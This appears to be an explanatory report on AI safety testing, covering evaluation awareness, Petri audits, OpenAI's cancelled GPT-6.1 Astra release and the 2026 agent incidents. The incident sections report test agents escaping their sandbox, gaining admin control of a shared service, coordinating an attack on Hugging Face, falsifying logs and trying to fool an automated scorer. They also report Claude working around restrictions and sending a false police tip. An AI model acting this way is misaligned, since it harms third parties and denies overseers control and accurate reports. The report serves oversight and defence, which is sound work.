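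An earlier Anthropic agent of the same type found seven of ten planted behaviours, but to confirm them, people had to read through many conversations that were merely suspicious. In *AuditBench*, giving the investigating agent summaries of Petri's conversations lowered its success rate from 35.5% to 30.9%, because the agent relied on them too much and asked fewer questions. With the summaries, it identified a planted concern for animal welfare in 37 of 64 attempts, compared with 60 using chat alone, but it spotted a habit of deferring to users more often (41 against 17). Petri's standard scenarios at the time were mostly about dramatic opportunities for sabotage, and its makers had not designed them to cover every kind of fault.

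Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios, for a total of 181. Two auditor models each ran every scenario, and three judge models from different companies scored every conversation, so each model tested received 1,086 scores (181 × 2 × 3). Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best overall. Grok 4 stood out for taking actions nobody had asked for and then misrepresenting them when questioned. The scores allow only comparisons between models, because they depend on the mix of scenarios. For example, adding 50 scenarios that tempt a model to lie would make every model look more deceptive.

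*Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. In May 2026 the company transferred the tool's development to the nonprofit Meridian Labs so that people would see the tool's results as "neutral and credible". The transfer makes Petri more independent, but a company that runs it on its own model still decides which scenarios to use and what to do about the results.

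### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, the results don't show how it behaves in ordinary use. It may behave better because somebody is checking, or worse because it concludes that nothing it does in a simulation has real consequences.

Suppose that a model recognises a share *r* of test conversations and behaves perfectly in all of those. Only the remaining *n*(1 − *r*) conversations say anything about real use, so after *n* clean conversations the upper bound on its failure rate is no longer 3/*n* but

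*p* ≈ 3 / (*n*(1 − *r*))

With 10,000 clean conversations and *r* = 0.8, the bound rises from 0.03% to 0.15%. At *r* = 0.99, it is 3%. At *r* = 1, the test provides no evidence, however many conversations the developer adds.

Nobody can yet measure *r* directly. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured something close to it by asking 12 models to tell test conversations from real ones. They asked each model up to five questions about each conversation and scored the conversation by the share of answers that pointed to a test. Their main result for each model is the probability that a randomly chosen test scores higher than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 at the top, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's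 older ones.

These figures probably overstate how often a model notices a test unprompted, since the researchers asked outright. They also depend on the models having answered honestly, which nobody has checked. The real conversations came from public collections, which may not resemble what a company's customers send.

A model may recognise a test without saying so, so counting how often it mentions one gives only a lower limit on how often it recognises one. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, saw Claude 3.7 Sonnet reason about being tested in up to a third of its runs on one kind of test. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites a rate of roughly 9% for Claude Opus 4.7 in one alignment evaluation. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) studies unspoken recognition using another planted behaviour, a marker that shows for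 each prompt whether the model has recognised a test.

It is less clear how much recognition changes behaviour. Abdelnabi and Salem found in 2025 that altering a model's awareness of being tested shifted its safety-related behaviour, by amounts that differed between models. Knecht and colleagues found in 2026 that reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. A test that a model recognises can therefore still be informative, but the test alone cannot show whether recognition affected the result. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) notes a case in which this doubt led an outside evaluator to decline to give an alignment assessment. That was more useful to readers than a clean result would have been, because it told them that the evidence was missing.

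#### Making tests more realistic

Petri 2.0 uses more believable scenarios to make models less likely to recognize that they are being tested. It also has a filter that makes the auditor rewrite implausible messages before sending them. Together, the two measures led to a median drop of 47.3% in how often Claude models said they were being tested. Anthropic has no firm evidence yet about how much the measures reduce cases where a model recognizes a test without saying so. When the added realism made the chance to misbehave less conspicuous, some models overlooked it, so the test revealed less about what they would have done if they had noticed it.

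Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave the auditor real instructions, tools and code from everyday use. This raised the audits' win rate in realism comparisons with real conversations from 4.6% to 32.8%, but did not significantly change how often models cheated on their tasks. That is mildly reassuring about earlier, less realistic audits of cheating, though at 32.8% the audits were probably still fairly easy to tell from real use.

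### The release that OpenAI cancelled

Bad behaviour in a test is usually stronger evidence than good behaviour, because a model that recognises a test has more reason to behave well than badly. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said this was because the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what people had asked of it without checking with them (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Geo News' *OpenAI scraps planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns* (2026) describes the same concerns as being about whether the model stayed within authorised limits and accurately reported its own actions.

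The two faults are worse together. If an agent exceeds its instructions but reports what it did, its owner can reverse the damage and tighten its permissions. If the agent instead gives a false report, the owner may not find out until the damage has spread.

After the GPT-4o update of 2025, OpenAI promised to block launches over behavioural problems. It did so, at real commercial cost, with GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had described as state-of-the-art in software engineering, cybersecurity and science. The case shows that a test can stop a release, but it doesn't show how many similar faults the tests miss. Planted flaws are meant to measure that.

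In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) credits OpenAI for the decision but objects that a private company should not be responsible for making it. A company under more financial pressure could see the same results and release the model.

### How much outsiders can see

Outside auditors can check such a judgement only if they can see what it was based on. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that high levels of assurance will probably require access to a model's weights and internal activity, or permission to retrain it. Auditors should also see incident reports, internal risk assessments, meeting notes and records of decisions. The planted-flaw experiments support the case for technical access. In the sandbagging game, the team's most effective method was to train the models, which evaluators cannot do if they can only send messages to a finished product.

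Access to documents matters because some questions are about the company and not the model. The research nonprofit METR had this access in 2025, when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models would sabotage the company's work. Anthropic gave METR unredacted copies of the full report and a draft of an internal review, answered written questions, and let METR interview key employees. METR tried to point out which of its conclusions relied on evidence that the public could not see. Anthropic's report relied partly on the company's own audits before release. Documents let a reviewer judge whether such an audit was sensible, but not whether a second team would have found something else.

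Deeper access also creates a security problem, because every outsider who can reach the weights is another person a thief could bribe or hack. RAND's stricter security levels limit direct access for this reason. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that auditors work inside secure environments where necessary. This protects the model, but the developer may then control which tools the auditors can bring and how long they can stay. Time also limits what auditors can find. The team in the sandbagging game had 240 person-hours, could retrain the models and had no release date to meet, but it still misjudged three models out of five.

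## When safety tests caused harm: the agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to. Over the following months, other cases came to light in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents had acted on real organisations' systems without permission.

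### The break-in at Hugging Face

The test, called ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. Each gives an agent a program with a known flaw and asks it to use that flaw to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the attack worked. OpenAI explains in its technical report on the incident that it runs such tests to learn how well a model can hack before deciding which safeguards the model needs. It had therefore switched off the filters that stop ordinary users from doing this kind of work. The agents ran in sandboxes without direct internet access, but they could install software from an internal service that they all shared. Agents had been misusing that service since the spring:

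| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 12–13 | During training, an agent leaves a note on the shared service asking for a missing file, and other agents find it |
| May 26 | Agents reach the internet through the service, and an OpenAI team notices some unauthorised activity around this time |
| June 26 | Agents gain administrator control of the service |
| June 27 | A security alert leads staff to the hacking test, and the on-call team advises that it need not stop |
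| July 4–6 | Agents overload the service. OpenAI discovers that they control it, rebuilds it and blocks the flaw they used |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet through a different flaw and start a new message board |
| July 10 | An agent finds Hugging Face users' credentials exposed online and shares them |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face, which then shuts them out |
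| July 16 | Hugging Face announces that it has had a security incident |
| July 19–20 | An alert about other activity leads OpenAI to discover its agents' role |
| July 21 | OpenAI tells the public |

The agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from a foothold on one server to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its own customers' data.

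Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to the public.

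### What the agents were after

OpenAI had unintentionally included some impossible tasks, in which the flaw an agent had to use could not give it the flag. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs have this problem. OpenAI counts 198 tasks out of 898 (22%) that no model has ever solved, yet these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board.

Agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and within hours they had worked out how to produce the flags without doing the tasks. But they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and concluded from it that an automated scorer would check their records and reject any flag obtained by cheating. They began looking for ways to fool the scorer, and some reasoned that Hugging Face might hold records of other test runs that would show how the scorer worked. METR concludes that the attack's main purpose was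 to understand the scorer, not to steal answers, while OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions online. If METR is right, keeping answers off the internet would not have removed the motive for the attack.

OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check. According to METR, the agents could have earned full marks by submitting the flags they had worked out in the first few hours.

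The agents' written reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined anyway, partly because they expected the results to help everyone on the board and partly because they were generally inclined to help other agents. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board at that stage took part. One agent, highlighted in the discussion under the forum copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, judged the plan malicious and refused.

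Agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors see. METR, however, found false entries in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts OpenAI gave it. OpenAI and METR may be referring to different logs, and the false entries METR found were all small, obvious experiments. But investigators can no longer assume that such transcripts are accurate.

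METR's figures for how many agents took part are probably more reliable than its account of their motive. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had most of them read by AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR found that these agents made errors, tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying, and could have lied without anyone noticing. OpenAI also set the scope of the investigation and could remove non-public information from the report. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 in free computing credits. It acknowledges knowing that such a report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and says it stands by its conclusions.

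### Other incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic

An OpenAI agent had already entered another organisation's system before the Hugging Face attack. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) reports that in June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not hear about it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

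Anthropic disclosed intrusions by its own models nine days after OpenAI's announcement. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that several models, including Mythos 5, gained unauthorised access to real systems during hacking tests before release. The test environment was connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs.

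A second review, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9), covered everyday work as well as tests. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal. In one case from July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026). The website marked the tip as spam. Anthropic took two months to detect and report the incident, a delay the police called "unacceptable".

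OpenAI was faster in the Hugging Face case, but it still took about nine days from the first intrusion to connect its agents with the attack. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation who say that OpenAI noticed only well after the threat had been contained and the FBI had been alerted. This is consistent with OpenAI's own dates, which show that it contacted Hugging Face on July 17 as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

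### Were these failures foreseeable?

Researchers had described much of the danger in advance. The 2015 agenda of Russell and colleagues raised the possibility of attacks from within a contained system. *AI Security Priorities*, by Gekker and colleagues, described the field "as of early 2026", months before the break-in. It ranked threat models of AI attacking its own host infrastructure fifth for cost-effectiveness. It cited 2025 research in which agents doing harmless tasks, with no malicious instructions, exploited security flaws when they met an obstacle. It also warned that agents could run thousands of probes in parallel and that one compromised agent could spread its influence to others.

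Their threat model differs from what happened in two ways. It mostly assumes that a human or another AI system directs the attack, although Gekker and colleagues note that most of the same work would help if a model attacked on its own. It also concentrates on the computers that host the agent. OpenAI's agents did attack such computers, and on July 19 some of them gained administrator control of part of OpenAI's cloud systems. But the agents did their best-known damage at a company that had nothing to do with the test. A company that followed the priority closely would have studied how an agent might take over its servers, but might not have studied which other organizations the agent could reach from them.

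Test environments had also become a recognised research subject. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published the same month as the attack, has a section on secure infrastructure for evaluations.

OpenAI's own records are stronger evidence that the incidents were foreseeable than any of these publications. By July 6 the company had seen agents leave one another messages, reach the internet without permission and take control of an internal service. OpenAI reports that the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or understand why it mattered. It concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

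The scale of the cooperation was harder to predict. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal account by one of the people who investigated the incident for METR, called the attack "a major warning shot". But the June takeover was reason enough for OpenAI to keep the tests stopped until it understood what the agents had been doing, even if it could not predict that hundreds of agents would organise an attack on another company.

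### What the companies changed

#### Isolation

OpenAI's sandboxes had no direct internet connection, but the agents reached the internet through the shared software service, which had one. OpenAI has since removed that service from its research sandboxes. High-risk code now has to run in separate virtual machines behind two independent layers of network controls. OpenAI says the new design allows for the failure of any single machine or service.

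Anthropic went further in October and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This would have prevented the false police tip if the tip was sent during a test, but it also makes tests less realistic. To test how an agent behaves on the web, a company now has to simulate the web, and models are getting better at detecting simulations.

#### Least access

Until July, many of OpenAI's research agents used the same login for the shared service, which gave them all the same access and made it harder for staff to tell them apart. OpenAI stopped giving new tests this login when it rebuilt the service, but the agents still built a message board within two days, using only the permission they needed to install software. Least privilege limits what each agent can do alone, but it does much less to limit what agents can do together if they share a service that lets one see traces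 of another's activity.

#### Live monitoring

The June 27 alert worked as intended. It reached staff within a day of the takeover, and they traced it to the right test, but no rule required them to stop the test. OpenAI now has AI monitors read its agents' reasoning and actions, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes when a monitor finds something worrying. If the staff on call cannot establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the work. This pause rule is probably more important than the monitors, because it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue.

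An hour's delay in stopping the agents would have been too long to prevent the first theft but short enough to prevent most of the damage. On July 11, agents posted Hugging Face's internal credentials on the message board 26 minutes after first obtaining data from its servers, but they did not run their own commands on those servers until about 11 hours later. OpenAI also says its current monitors would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in. That is encouraging, although it is easier to detect a known incident in old records than an unfamiliar one as it happens.

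Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a faster method. A classifier checks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. It blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This removes the delay, but false alarms will interrupt legitimate tests, especially hacking tests, which involve aggressive probing.

Both companies' methods work better when agents are open about what they are doing. METR found that the agents tried to falsify records of their actions but made no apparent effort to disguise their reasoning. A later model's reasoning might be harder to read, especially if its training had penalised reasoning about cheating, as in the experiment by Baker and colleagues.

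#### Prompt incident reports

A quick report lets the victim change stolen passwords and look for other damage, and it lets both sides combine their evidence. Hugging Face's investigation had found the name of one of OpenAI's servers, and OpenAI's preserved files contained stolen Hugging Face credentials, so for several days each company had evidence that the other lacked. By the time OpenAI called on July 20, Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials.

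OpenAI is drawing up a protocol that defines which kinds of agent behaviour staff must escalate, who can stop a test and who coordinates warnings to affected organisations. Hugging Face's chief executive asked for more, including the release of the attack's details for others to study and $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* (2026). OpenAI published a detailed report on August 26, the same day as METR, but Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, pointed out that OpenAI still had not disclosed everything. OpenAI withheld some details from METR's published report, including some of the context on how it had trained and used the main model.

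That omission matters because the behaviour may have begun in training. OpenAI says that models were rewarded in training for solving tasks with tools they were not supposed to use, and that such probing increased during one of the training runs behind the main model. No outsider has checked this, because METR's investigation did not cover training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's proposal that investigators examine whether particular training runs caused the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would address the cause. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months, and suggests publishing the basic facts first. One commenter on the forum copy of METR's report wanted the law to require such investigations after serious incidents, with access like that of the US agency that investigates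 air crashes.

### The lawsuit and the European inquiries

On November 16, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (November 2026). The warnings of May and June are therefore likely to be important evidence, and much of what the public knows about them comes from OpenAI's own report. If publishing that report hurts OpenAI in court, other companies may publish less about their next incident. A legal duty to report would reduce that risk, because companies could no longer protect themselves by staying silent.

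OpenAI says that the agents' actions were unintended, that the main model was a research prototype never meant for release, and that its products have protections the test lacked. In early experiments, the instructions and software it uses in its products made agents more than 100 times less likely to attack systems outside their task. This is reassuring for OpenAI's customers but less helpful as a defence of the tests, because it means OpenAI ran its least restrained agents without protections it already had. Some of these protections have to be off for a hacking test to measure anything, but the test can still include an instruction to stay within bounds.

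By mid-October, the European Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, as The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026). In early December, the Commission was still assessing their replies and could open formal investigations that month.

### Ordinary lapses or a new kind of risk?

Security engineers would recognize much of what went wrong. Agents shared a login, staff let a test continue after an alert, two companies misunderstood each other about an internet connection, and strangers had left passwords exposed online. Not every incident required an unusually capable model. The false police tip came from Haiku 4.5, part of Anthropic's least capable line of models. One interpretation is that the companies need to apply the precautions that banks and hospitals already use. OpenAI partly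 agrees, writing that basic measures such as least privilege, isolation and strong authentication remain as vital as ever.

The events of July 5 to July 8 are difficult to fit into that account. OpenAI found the flaw that had given agents control of its service, blocked it and rebuilt the service. Within about a day of the tests restarting, agents had found another way to the internet through a previously unknown flaw. Most organisations keep intruders out by repairing known weaknesses, which is usually enough because skilled attackers are scarce and have other targets. Here the attackers were already inside, and they were tens of thousands of agents with hacking skills.

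Numbers change the calculation even if each agent is unlikely to escape. Suppose that one agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way out. Among 20,000 agents working independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)²⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 86%

If that agent can post its method on a message board, every other agent can use the method. The agents also cooperated. METR describes some that risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the others, and it judges that together they reached results that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, even if it ran for a very long time.

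Ordinary lapses therefore explain why the activity lasted for months, but correcting them probably would not have contained these agents. Testing one agent provides little evidence that an environment can hold 20,000, so the environment has to be safe even when some of them get past the first barrier. RAND's stricter security levels for model weights follow the same principle. OpenAI has adopted it for its research systems, but is testing the new defences mainly with its own staff and models. A stronger test would let an outside team deploy thousands of cooperating agents against the rebuilt environment, with nothing beyond it that they could harm if they escaped.
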